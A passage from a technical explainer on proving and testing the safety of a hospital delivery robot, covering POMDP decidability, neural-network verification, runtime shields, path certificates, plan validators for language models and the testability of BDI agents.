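The hospital can avoid undecidability by asking a narrower question. Its monthly limit covers thirty days, and a finite model has only finitely many relevant policies over a fixed number of steps. An algorithm could in principle compare them all, though this may take far too long. The engineer can also limit the policy's memory. Littman and colleagues found that deciding whether a good enough policy of a given small size exists is NP-complete, even when the robot cannot fully observe the state. If none exists, a policy with more memory might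 still work.

Requiring harm to have probability zero makes the open-ended problem decidable, because only the belief support matters. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, one for each non-empty set of states. The checker can then work backwards as Scerri and colleagues' planner did, but with supports in place of states. It first rules out every support that contains a collision, then keeps ruling out supports from which every action could lead to one already ruled out. The robot can stay safe for ever from any support that remains.

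The procedure always finishes, but twenty states already give 1,048,575 possible supports. If the states are instead built from twenty true-or-false facts, there are over a million states, and the number of possible supports has more than 315,000 digits. Observations rule out many supports in practice, but no method can avoid the difficulty in every case, because the problem is EXPTIME-complete and such problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. Most researchers believe the same of NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) proves that the safe policy may also need an exponentially large memory.

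Good algorithms can still solve large cases. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) presents a method for robots that must reach a goal with probability one and never enter a bad state. The method works backwards from supports already shown to be safe, adding another whenever a logic solver quickly finds a simple policy that leads from it to a safe support. It handled models with billions of supports. Every support it accepts is safe, but the basic method may miss some safe ones. The result depends only on which events are possible, so a wrong estimate of how often people stand behind a corner would not affect it.

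A requirement of zero risk would never allow the delivery robot to travel at full speed, however many clear readings it took. The hospital needs a limit on the probability of harm instead, but whether a plan can meet such a limit is undecidable for open-ended operation.

Analysing belief supports can also give wrong answers when the requirement is more complicated than avoiding a bad state. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states and a single signal, so the agent learns nothing from what it observes. The agent must eventually stop visiting one of the states but cannot guarantee that it will. The analysis can still report success, because the support contains both states and does not show which one the agent is in.

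Belly and colleagues found exact algorithms for classes of POMDPs in which the agent is certain to learn the full state again and again. A delivery robot learns its own position when it returns to its charger, but not who is standing behind each corner, so a model that includes those people may not belong to these classes.

### Checking one decision by a neural network

Some robots use a neural network as their policy. The network takes sensor readings as numbers and computes an action through layers of simple units called neurons. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The robot's sensors are slightly inaccurate, so an engineer wants to prove that the network will not choose "forward" for any reading within a certain distance of the expected one. This is single-step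 verification, which covers one decision over a range of inputs but not what happens next.

Testing a thousand readings would leave infinitely many untested. A verifier therefore has to reason about the whole range, and a very small invented network is enough to show how. It sets the delivery robot's speed y, in metres per second, from one sensor value x between −1 and 1. It has two neurons:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

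The engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The true maximum is 1, because a and b are never both above zero.

An exact search treats each neuron as either on or off. Once the verifier has fixed which neurons are on, the network is a simple linear formula whose largest output can be found directly. Two neurons have at most four on/off combinations, but a hundred can have more than 10³⁰. A good solver can rule out many of these early, but Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The theorem applies to networks made of linear pieces, like this one.

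Bound propagation is much faster. The verifier calculates a range for each neuron and passes it on to the next layer. Since a and b each lie between 0 and 1, y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide, because the calculation ignores that a and b cannot both be 1. Part of the range is above 1.5, so the verifier cannot use it to prove that y stays below 1.5.

Better verifiers bound each neuron with linear functions of the input. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out and y is at most 1, which proves the property.

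Branch-and-bound reaches the same result by splitting the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and y is again at most 1. Neither half can produce an unsafe speed, so the whole range is safe. On larger networks the verifier splits only the parts where its bounds are still too loose, but in the worst case it needs exponentially many splits.

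The estimated outputs prove the policy safe only if none of them are in the unsafe set. If all of them are, the policy is unsafe. If only some are, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce those outputs. The verifier then has to tighten its bounds, split the range or find an actual input that causes an unsafe action.

### The networks that verifiers can take on

An annual competition tests verification tools on neural networks of very different sizes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The table gives the sizes of some of the networks used, but a network's inclusion does not mean that a tool proved every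 property for it.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Effective inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a neural controller | 275 | 6 |
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

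A typical problem about an image classifier is only to determine whether small changes to one picture can alter its label, so the largest network is less impressive than it looks. A hospital would want a proof that covers every picture with a person in it, including a person half hidden by a trolley, and nobody knows how to write that set as ranges of pixel values. Farrell and colleagues likewise list scale and the limited range of properties that engineers can express among the current challenges. The control-system benchmarks in the table have only a handful of inputs, and their networks are thousands of times smaller than the biggest image classifier.

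Verifiers are improving quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a new technique in the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, that discards parts of a problem already shown to be safe. The technique could cut both problem size and running time by more than half when checking the functions engineers use to prove a controller stable. The same tool won again in 2026.

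Finding all the inputs that lead a network to an unsafe action takes much more computation than checking whether any exist. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for finding them all. On one small benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one covered 90.8% of the unsafe inputs in 12.8 seconds.

A proof may also not hold for the program on the robot, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules for this reason. Under the old rules, one tool could prove a property while another claimed to refute it with an input that broke it only within the permitted rounding error. Counterexamples are now checked against the exact specification, but results very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

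Memory makes the networks harder to check. A robot that takes several readings at a corner may use a recurrent network, which carries a set of internal numbers from one step to the next. The verifier should consider only the numbers that a real sequence of readings could produce, but Marzari and colleagues report that standard methods usually include impossible ones too. These methods may then reject a safe policy because of a situation that could never arise.

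### Many safe steps can still end in a collision

Suppose an engineer has proved that the delivery robot's network never steers more than two centimetres off course in a single step. If the robot drifts that far in the same direction for 25 steps, it could be half a metre off course and touching the wall, even though every step met its specification. To rule this out, a verifier has to analyse the robot and its surroundings together over many steps.

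Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a system as

next state = x + (F(x) + B u(x) + ε) δ

Here x is the current state, F describes how the state changes by itself, u(x) is the network's command, and B translates that command into motion. The term ε is a disturbance within known bounds, and δ is the length of the step. The system is safe if every run reaches the goal and no run enters a forbidden state at any step up to the horizon, the last step the proof covers.

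The verifier starts with the set of all possible initial states and calculates a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this at each step, and small overestimates build up. If the robot's true position always stays within a range one centimetre wide, but each step makes the calculated range 10% wider, that range will be 2.6 centimetres wide after ten steps and about 1.2 metres wide after fifty. By then it may overlap both walls of the corridor, although the robot never comes near either.

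Akinwande and colleagues reduce this problem by joining all the steps into one large calculation, so the verifier can use relationships between states at different steps. Their algorithm splits the range of states or the on-off settings of neurons wherever the bounds are too loose. But the joined calculation contains a copy of the network for every step, so a network with 100 neurons and a horizon of 50 steps gives 5,000 neurons to consider.

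Akinwande and colleagues report large improvements over earlier tools on test problems with at most 12 state variables, but write that leading tools still cannot handle the network sizes and dynamics of autonomy applications. The longest horizon that today's tools can manage depends on how long each step lasts, how widely the starting states vary and how fast the estimates spread. Marzari and colleagues add that the field lacks standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, which makes horizons hard to compare.

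A verifier of this type also assumes the worst-case disturbance. This works for a gust of wind or a slipping wheel. But if a person might step out at any moment, the worst case at full speed is a collision, and the proof fails however precise the bounds are. The verifier would have to include the probability that the person is there, which brings back the difficulties of planning with hidden states.

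Requirements about order or repetition add to the number of states. To check a temporal-logic formula, the verifier pairs every state of the system with every state of the automaton that tracks the formula. If a robot must visit ten rooms in any order, the automaton has to record which rooms the robot has visited, and there are 1,024 possible sets. Pairing these with the million states from twenty facts gives over a billion combined states, and each additional room doubles the total. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original.

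### Planners with no finished policy

All these methods need an explicit policy to check, and an online planner never produces one. In principle, the planning program is the policy, because it determines an action for every belief. But to check it as the corner policy was checked, an engineer would have to know what it does for every belief it could reach.

The robot can hold far too many different beliefs for an engineer to try them all. Suppose it keeps a separate probability for each of twenty corners, and the engineer rounds each one to the nearest 10%. That leaves eleven values per corner and about 6.7 × 10²⁰ combinations. A computer that ran the planner a thousand times a second would need around 21 billion years to try them all. Even then, the rounding would hide the differences that put a risk just above or just below 0.02%.

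The engineer also cannot rely on a proof that the optimal policy is safe, because the planner may not follow that policy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that a robot most likely cannot compute the actions of an optimal POMDP policy efficiently while running, even after unlimited preparation. Practical planners therefore approximate. Many simulate a random sample of possible futures until time runs out, so the same planner may choose different actions for the same belief from one run to the next, or on a faster processor.

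An engineer can still prove general facts about the planning program, for example that it always returns an action in time. The engineer can also add a shield that checks each action before the robot carries it out, so that safety does not depend on predicting the planner's choice.

### What better automated provers change

AI systems can now write difficult mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. They also write verification tools. Ladner and colleagues report that a team at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the second-placed tool in 2026, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It finished ahead of tools that research groups had developed over many years.

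For robot safety, the greatest benefit will probably come from finding proofs that exist but would take people too long to find. One useful kind of proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no robot action can make false. For example, if an engineer can show that the robot never enters a corner at full speed without three clear readings, a single argument covers every arrangement of people at every other corner, without listing a million states. Inventing a suitable invariant can take great ingenuity, but checking one is often much easier.

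An AI prover cannot make an undecidable problem decidable. Suppose a proof system never proves anything false and contains, for every POMDP and every limit, a proof either that a safe policy exists or that none does. A program could then decide the problem by checking all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled the case. Since no program can decide the problem, any proof system that never proves anything false must leave some cases without a proof either way, and no prover, however capable, can settle those cases within that system.

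Even where a proof exists, it may be too long to write down. A single bad input is enough to show that a neural network is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the network, but a proof of safety must account for every input. Most complexity theorists expect that some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system. If there were fast methods for every problem in NP, or even PSPACE, many of the checks in this section would become practical. The problem of avoiding harm with probability one in a POMDP would still take exponential time in the worst case, because that result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

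An engineer who cannot get a proof of everything can still shorten the horizon, limit the policy's memory or prove a narrower property.

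## Proving a narrower claim and enforcing it while the robot runs

An engineer who cannot prove that a robot is always safe can often prove a narrower claim. The claim might cover one planned path, or one simple policy for 200 steps. It might also cover only a shield that blocks unsafe actions as the robot runs, in which case the proof does not cover the planner itself.

### One path among uncertain obstacles

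Suppose the delivery robot has planned a path between parked beds and trolleys whose positions its sensors measure only roughly. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) shows how to compute a certificate for such a path. A certificate is a proof that another program can check quickly.

The method surrounds each obstacle with a "shadow", a region that contains the whole obstacle with probability at least 1 − ε. If the space the robot moves through touches none of the shadows, then

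P(collision) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

where εᵢ is the allowance for obstacle i sticking out of its shadow. The length of the path makes no difference. To get the tightest bound, the program enlarges each shadow until it almost touches the path. A trolley at the far end of the corridor gets an enormous shadow and adds almost nothing to the sum, while a bed beside the path gets a small shadow and contributes most of the risk. In one example, Axelrod and colleagues could not certify a path when every obstacle had the same ε, but could when each had its own.

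Certifying even very small risks takes little computation. The program certified a risk of 0.0022% with six collision checks per obstacle, whereas a simulation would need about 45,000 runs on average to produce one failure at that rate. A planner that kept only paths with a certified risk below 0.5% found a way out of a box with two exits, and its final path had a certified risk below 0.26%. All of these tests were computer examples.

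The proof assumes that obstacles have flat faces and that errors in the measured faces follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. It also assumes that the robot has detected every obstacle and that none of them moves. The certificate therefore suits parked beds, but it does not help at the blind corner, because the robot computes no shadow for a person its sensor has missed.

Replanning can also undermine a certificate. Axelrod and colleagues describe a robot that must keep its collision risk below 30%. It takes a path with a risk of almost 30%, nearly all of it from the first obstacle. Once past that obstacle, it switches to a riskier path, with almost 30% risk still ahead. Every path it followed met the limit, but its total risk is almost 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. An online planner replans at every step, so it could do this repeatedly. The planner can prevent this by adding the risk already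 taken to the risk of the remaining path and keeping the sum under the limit.

### A simple policy for a fixed number of steps

A decision tree is a policy that applies a series of tests, such as whether the speed is above 0.5, and ends in an action. It is easier to verify than a neural network because it is simpler. As with a network, the verifier calculates a set at each step that contains every state the system could reach. Here the sets are boxes, and the verifier splits them wherever the tree's tests divide them, so that each piece has a single action. If no box touches an unsafe state by the last step, the policy is safe for that many steps.

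If a box touches an unsafe state, the engineer gets a counterexample. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) used these counterexamples for further training. The policy can't save a pole that has already fallen over, so the program traces the box back to an earlier point. Half of the new training runs then start from these dangerous regions and half from ordinary starting states. The verifier checks the new policy, and the loop continues.

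The researchers tried this on two standard control problems. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole balanced for 200 steps. Policies were provably safe for an average of 63.8 steps before the extra training and at least 92.7 after it. The same amount of training without counterexamples raised the average to at least 85.2, so the counterexamples account for only part of the gain. No policy was proved safe for all 200 steps, and in 40 of 48 runs the verifier ran out of memory. The average score also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500.

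In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. None of the 12 original policies passed. In 53 of 60 runs, the loop produced a proof covering every starting position, compared with 46 of 60 without counterexamples, and the average score rose from 84 to 92. These proofs show that the car arrives in time, not that it avoids harm.

The CartPole results also show why a good score is weak evidence of safety. König and colleagues selected six policies with nearly perfect scores, and the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. A failed proof can be a false alarm, because the boxes are slightly too large, but they found real failures in two of the policies. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance of including such a state.

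The verifier works only on systems whose motion is exactly known and involves no chance. CartPole and MountainCar are also small systems, with four and two state variables respectively. A hospital could verify a docking controller this way, but not a robot's whole journey through a ward full of people.

### Shields with a limit on probability

When the limit is zero, a shield can block every action that might lead to a state where harm is no longer avoidable. The robot then never causes the harm within the model, and the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

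Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, when the limit is between zero and one, no shield can always keep the robot within it without interfering with policies that already obey it. A hospital version of their example shows why. A lift takes a robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. Each floor has one corridor where the robot is certain to hit something and one where it never does, and the limit on collisions is 50%. A policy that takes the bad corridor on only one floor is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both floors always leads to a collision. When the robot chooses the bad corridor on floor 1, the shield has no information about what it would have done on floor 2. A shield that allows the bad corridor on both floors is therefore unsafe, and one that blocks it on either floor interferes with a policy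 that obeyed the limit.

A common compromise, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if the extra risk is too large. This doesn't guarantee a limit on the total risk, because many small risks can add up. Heck and colleagues therefore built shields that keep the total under the limit, although they also block some safe policies. One version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it calculates the highest risk any policy could reach if the blocked choices were allowed. If that risk is within the limit, it allows them from the next run on. It waits until then because changing the rules during a run could let an unsafe policy through.

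The table shows results for policies that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each pair gives the probability of harm and the share of actions the shield allowed.

| Task | Limit | Harm with no shield | Zero-risk shield | δ-shield | Shield that learns between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Power management | 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79% |
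| Drone delivery | 5% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |

In the power-management task, the δ-shield allowed every action, so the harm stayed at 47.9% even though the limit was 1%. The learning shield stayed within every limit, but when the limit was strict it allowed little more freedom than the zero-risk shield. It made at least 700 decisions a second, which is fast enough for a robot, and used less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. Its proof requires the complete MDP with correct probabilities, and the robot must always know its state.

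### Shields for a planner that cannot see the state

A robot that cannot see its state needs a shield that works with beliefs. Sheng and colleagues added such a shield to POMCP, an online planner that simulates thousands of possible futures before each action. They use the method of Junges and colleagues to compute a set of safe belief supports before the robot starts. While the robot runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead outside this set.

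The shield can remove unsafe actions once, just before the planner starts simulating, or it can check every action inside the simulations. Checking inside the simulations usually earned more reward, because the planner didn't base its estimates on futures that the shield would forbid. The table gives averages over ten runs for this version, with the map or model split into parts.

| Test | States | Unsafe visits, no shield | Unsafe visits, shield | Reward, no shield → shield | Seconds per step, no shield → shield |
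| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding obstacles | 37 | 1.0 | 0 | 979 → 969 | 0.09 → 0.16 |
| Driving with limited fuel | 1,081 | 192.1 | 0 | −199 → 934 | 1.54 → 0.62 |
| Sampling rocks | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 0 | 1,008 → 540 | 0.87 → 1.40 |

When fuel was limited, the shield kept the robot away from places where it would run out, so the robot also reached its goal more often. In the rock test, the shield reduced the reward by almost half.

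Ten runs without an unsafe visit would prove little by themselves. The guarantee comes from the computed set of supports, and it depends on the shield using the true support. POMCP represents a belief by a sample of possible states, and Sheng and colleagues warn that the sample may omit an unsafe one. For the delivery robot, the chance that somebody is behind the corner after three clear readings is 0.0024%, so a sample of 10,000 states has about a 79% chance of containing no state with a person there. A shield with a limit of zero should never allow full speed there, but one that relies on this sample would usually treat the corner as empty.

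Computing the shield takes the most computation, for the worst-case reasons already given. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides maps into regions and computes a smaller shield for each. On a grid with 257 states, this cut the time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. On one with 401 states, the undivided computation did not finish within the time limit, but the divided one took 1,605 seconds. However, a divided shield can fail to account for a safe escape, as in Sheng and colleagues' example of a robot that could get to safety by going back through another room.

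An engineer can build these shields without measuring a sensor's error rate, but Carr and colleagues note that the robot may still violate its specification if the model omits a transition that can happen.

### Error rates known only from tests

To check the hospital's limit of 0.02%, engineers have to estimate probabilities. Suppose they stand a person behind the corner 100 times and the sensor misses the person 10 times. The best estimate of the miss rate is 10%, but a somewhat worse sensor could have produced the same result by luck. A standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a range that contains the true rate with at least 95% confidence. Here, the range is 4.9% to 17.6%.

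A cautious shield calculates the risk using the worst rate in the range. The table shows this risk for the robot after one clear reading, assuming all the other numbers in the example are exact.

| Trials with a person | Misses | Highest plausible miss rate | Collision risk at that rate | Robot's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2 | 31.7% | 0.034% | creep |
| 50 | 5 | 21.8% | 0.023% | creep |
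| 100 | 10 | 17.6% | 0.019% | full speed |
| 1,000 | 100 | 12.0% | 0.013% | full speed |

The sensor misses one person in ten in every row, but the robot may use full speed only when enough trials support that figure.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, extended this idea to whole sequences of actions. Their shield keeps a range of beliefs that includes every belief consistent with the readings so far and with the plausible error rates. It also uses a simpler shield, designed for a robot that knows its state. It allows an action only if, under every belief in the range, the simpler shield would permit the action with probability at least β. If each permitted action keeps the robot safe for one step with probability at least γ, the robot stays safe for H steps with probability at least

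(βγ)ᴴ

provided the robot starts safe and the true error rates lie inside the intervals. The engineer chooses how confident to be that they do.

The bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. In the tests γ was 1, so with β at 0.95 the guarantee for 20 steps is only 36%. To guarantee 99% over 20 steps, βγ would have to be at least 0.9995. The robots did better than the bound but still failed often. The table compares three shields, each at the setting that gave it the fewest failures in 200 simulated runs. A run is "stuck" when the shield blocks every action.

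| Shield | Aircraft taxiing: failed, stuck, completed | Grid with obstacles: failed, stuck, completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range of error rates | 25.5%, 21.5%, 53% | 5.5%, 80.5%, 14% |
| Single estimated error rate | 35.5%, 15.5%, 49% | 16%, 52.5%, 31.5% |
| Belief supports only | 9%, 91%, 0% | 1%, 99%, 0% |

Allowing for a range of rates reduced failures, but on the grid it also cut completed runs by more than half. The grid has 50 states and only three possible observations, so the robot often cannot tell which actions are safe. The shield based on belief supports blocked nearly every action because it treats unlikely possibilities the same as likely ones. In CartPole, where an observation almost identifies the state, the simple shields completed at least 97% of runs and never got stuck, so a more elaborate shield would add little.

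Computing with ranges is also slow. On the taxiing problem, each decision took 83 milliseconds, compared with about 0.009 milliseconds for a single estimate. Both are fast enough for a delivery robot, but the range method was impractical on CartPole, which has 82 states, and on a fuel problem with 344 states.

### Sets of possible states

Conformal prediction handles perception errors by having the sensor software output a set of possible states instead of one. Engineers use a separate collection of labelled examples, the calibration data, to decide how large the sets must be. If new cases come from the same source as the calibration data, the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the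 set.

The 95% is an average over all cases, which can be misleading when danger is rare. Nobody is at the corner 98% of the time, so software that always output "nobody" would satisfy a 95% guarantee without ever detecting a person. The hospital would need a separate guarantee for the cases in which someone is there.

Scarbro and colleagues tested their shield in a simulation where a small wheeled robot stood in for an aircraft following a taxiway's centre line. They collected 5,500 images and divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states. Raising the confidence level made failures rarer but enlarged the sets, so the robot more often had no permitted action. Checking a model of the system over 30 steps took 0.2 to 1.5 seconds.

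The calibration images came from random positions, but a shielded robot visits some positions much more often than others, so the 95% figure may not hold once the robot is running. Scarbro and colleagues left a safety guarantee for the shielded robot to future work. In a later comparison on simulated taxiing, Scarbro and Mangal found that at 99.5% confidence the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95% confidence it failed in 75% and never got stuck. The shield with a range of error rates failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The conformal shield ignores earlier readings, which an engineer who has a model of how the state changes can also use.

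### Validators for plans from language models

Some robots get their plans from a language model, which may produce a list of actions that is impossible to carry out. Engineers can place a validator between the language model and the robot. The validator uses a description of each action that lists its preconditions (the facts that must be true before the action) and its effects. It starts with the current facts, checks the first action's preconditions, updates the facts with the action's effects, and moves to the next action. Some validators also check that the goal is met at the end.

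This takes a single pass through the plan and catches many mistakes. If the plan has the robot hand over a box it has not picked up, or drive through a locked door, the validator rejects it. But many validators check only whether each action's preconditions hold, and an action that meets them can still be harmful. Driving round the corner at full speed may require only that the robot is at the corner and the corridor is open. Deleting Weld and Etzioni's document paper.tex requires only that the file exists.

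A validator of this kind also assumes that each action has its intended effect. If a robot overshoots on one move in five, as in the grid that Sheng and colleagues used, a five-move plan goes entirely as intended only 33% of the time. The validator does not check what happens the other 67% of the time. It may also rely on facts that have changed since the robot last looked, such as whether a door is open, although rechecking the preconditions just before each action helps.

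When a validator rejects a plan, the system usually prompts the language model for another. This can raise the share of tasks on which the robot carries out a harmful plan. Suppose that out of 100 plans, the validator rejects 60 as impossible and passes the other 40, of which 36 are good and 4 are harmful. If the robot stops after a rejection, it carries out a harmful plan on 4% of tasks. If the system keeps prompting until a plan passes, the figure rises to 4 out of 40, or 10%.

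Engineers can make the validator stricter by adding safety conditions to the preconditions. If full speed required three clear readings, the validator would reject any plan that used full speed without them. But it could not work out that three is the right number, because that comes from a probability calculation.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the hospital wants to claim and on which assumptions its engineers can defend. One robot may need several methods.

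| Claim | Suitable method | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot never enters an operating theatre | Zero-risk shield over belief supports | The model includes every possible movement and position error |
| This route has at most a 0.1% risk of hitting parked beds | Certificate for the path | The robot has detected every bed, and no bed moves |
| The docking controller stays in its lane for 200 steps | Decision tree with a reachability check | The motion is predictable and involves few variables |
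| The battery runs out on at most 1% of shifts | MDP shield with a probability limit | The battery level is visible and the probabilities are right |
| Full speed at the corner carries at most a 0.02% risk | Shield with a range of error rates | The sensor performs on the ward as it did in the trials |

If several methods fit, the engineer should prefer the one whose assumptions are easiest to check.

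### A valid proof about the wrong sensor

All of these proofs have the form "if the model is right, the robot is safe". Suppose the model gives the sensor a miss rate of 10%, but on the ward the sensor misses people 30% of the time. Perhaps the engineers tested it with colleagues standing up, and many patients use wheelchairs. After a clear reading, the true probability that somebody is there is

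(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.006 / 0.937 = 0.64%

Multiplying by the 5% chance of a hit gives a collision risk of 0.032%, above the limit of 0.02%. The planner still calculates a risk of 0.0107% and sends the robot round at full speed. The proof contains no mistake, because the robot would have stayed within the limit if the sensor had missed 10% of people.

The same error matters more under the stricter policy, which requires three clear readings. Its risk depends on the cube of the miss rate, so tripling the miss rate makes the risk about 27 times as high. The chance of a collision in thirty days rises from 0.7% to about 18%, above the hospital's limit of 1%. Extra readings make the robot safer, but they also make the calculated risk more sensitive to an error in the miss rate.

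Engineers can allow for a wider range of miss rates. One clear reading keeps the risk within 0.02% per crossing for any miss rate up to about 18.7%. If the engineers allow for 30%, the robot needs two clear readings, which bring the risk down to 0.010%. To meet the monthly limit, it needs six clear readings instead of three, which take longer, and false alarms make it creep at 26% of empty corners instead of 14%. These figures still assume that the errors are independent.

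The engineers have to choose the wider range themselves, because a Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for chance variation in the trials but not for differences between the trials and the ward. With 100 misses in 1,000 trials, the interval's upper limit would be 12%, however badly the sensor performed with wheelchairs on the ward.

The robot can also monitor its assumptions while it works by counting the people it meets after a clear reading. In 1,000 crossings, about five days' work, it should meet about two if the miss rate is 10%, as the model assumes, and about six if it is 30%. The total number of alarms is less useful because it should fall only from 67 to 63 at the higher miss rate, and chance alone often changes it by more than that.

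If the monitor is set to warn after counting five such people, then over those five days it has about a 5% chance of a false warning and a 71% chance of detecting the bad sensor. Under the single-reading policy, the robot has about a 26% chance of hitting someone in that time. The monitor is slow because only about 20 of the 1,000 crossings have anybody behind the corner. A nurse who saw the planner's figure of 10% might question it sooner.

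Once an assumption looks doubtful, the robot needs a safe fallback action. At the corner, it can creep every time until someone retests the sensor. This adds four seconds to each crossing it would have made at full speed, or about twelve minutes a day. The fallback also rests on an assumption, that creeping is as harmless in reality as it is in the model.

A robot also needs a fallback for when its shield blocks every action. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that it could take another reading, stop or call a human operator. Stopping is a poor choice in front of a fire exit, and calling an operator works only if it happens rarely. With the most cautious usable shield, the robot got stuck in 80.5% of runs on the grid with obstacles, and an operator would have had to take over each time.

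## Testing what has not been proved

A proof cannot establish whether the model it relies on matches the ward, so the engineers have to run the robot and watch. One collision refutes the claim that the robot never hits anyone, but a run without a collision shows only that the robot was safe that time. The value of testing therefore depends on how many different runs are possible and how many the engineers try.

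### How many ways a task can go

*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) counts the ways an agent can carry out a task. Programmers write several plans for each of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent's goals, and the agent picks one that suits the circumstances instead of computing a plan from scratch. An agent whose goal is to get home might take the train if one is due, cycle if it isn't raining, or catch the bus. If the trains are late, the agent gives up on that plan and tries another.

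Suppose every goal has j plans, every plan above the bottom level has k subgoals, and the program has d layers of goals. Ignore failures for now, and let N(d) be the number of ways to achieve the top goal. With one layer the agent just picks a plan, so N(1) = j. With more layers it picks one of j plans and then has to achieve all k subgoals, each of which it can do in N(d − 1) ways:

N(d) = j × N(d − 1)ᵏ

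This gives N(2) = j^(k + 1) and N(3) = j^(k² + k + 1). The exponent is the sum 1 + k + k² + … with d terms, so for k above 1:

N(d) = j^((kᵈ − 1)/(k − 1))

For j = 2, k = 2 and d = 3, the exponent is 7 and there are 128 successful paths. A test team could simulate them all in an afternoon.

Retrying after a failure changes the picture. Take a goal at the bottom level with two plans, the lift and the ramp, each consisting of one action. Without retries there are two successful paths. With retries there are four, because the lift may fail before the ramp works, or the other way round. A plan one level up needs two such goals, so it can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It also has an action of its own before, between and after the two goals. Counting every point at which an action or a goal can fail gives 31 ways for the plan to fail. The goal above it has two plans of this kind, and the agent can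 succeed with the first plan it tries or fail with that one and succeed with the other:

2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024

Without retries, there are 8 paths at this level. One level up, allowing retries increases the number of paths from 128 to 6.33 × 10¹². At a million simulated runs a second, trying each of those paths once would take 73 days.

| Program | Plans per goal | Successful paths, no retries | Successful paths, with retries |
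| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 goals, 42 plans, 62 actions | 2 | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² |
| 91 goals, 273 plans, 363 actions | 3 | 1.6 million | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 259 goals, 518 plans, 776 actions | 2 | 1.1 trillion | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

Engineers would not want to remove the retries, because they make the agent far more reliable. If each action fails 5% of the time, the program in the middle row fails at its task 72% of the time without retries and 0.81% of the time with them.

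The number of paths stays large even without those that involve improbably many failures. When Winikoff and Cranefield counted only the middle program's paths on which at most a tenth of the actions fail, about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths remained. They acknowledged that real programs are never as regular as the trees they analysed, but a tiny irregular program with two plans, one of which leads back to the original goal, still had 3.8 × 10¹³ successful paths of up to 62 actions.

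These totals don't apply to a planner that computes its actions afresh, since it has no library of plans to count. But they show that even a modest ability to recover from failure quickly produces more paths than anyone could test.

### Testing every branch instead

Software testers rarely try to cover every path. A common alternative is branch coverage, which requires the tests to take each branch of the program at least once, in any combination. *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) calculates the minimum number of tests this takes for the same programs. The smallest program needs 78 tests and the largest, with 259 goals, needs 808. The middle program needs 2,961 because it has three plans per goal, and so more alternatives to fall back on.

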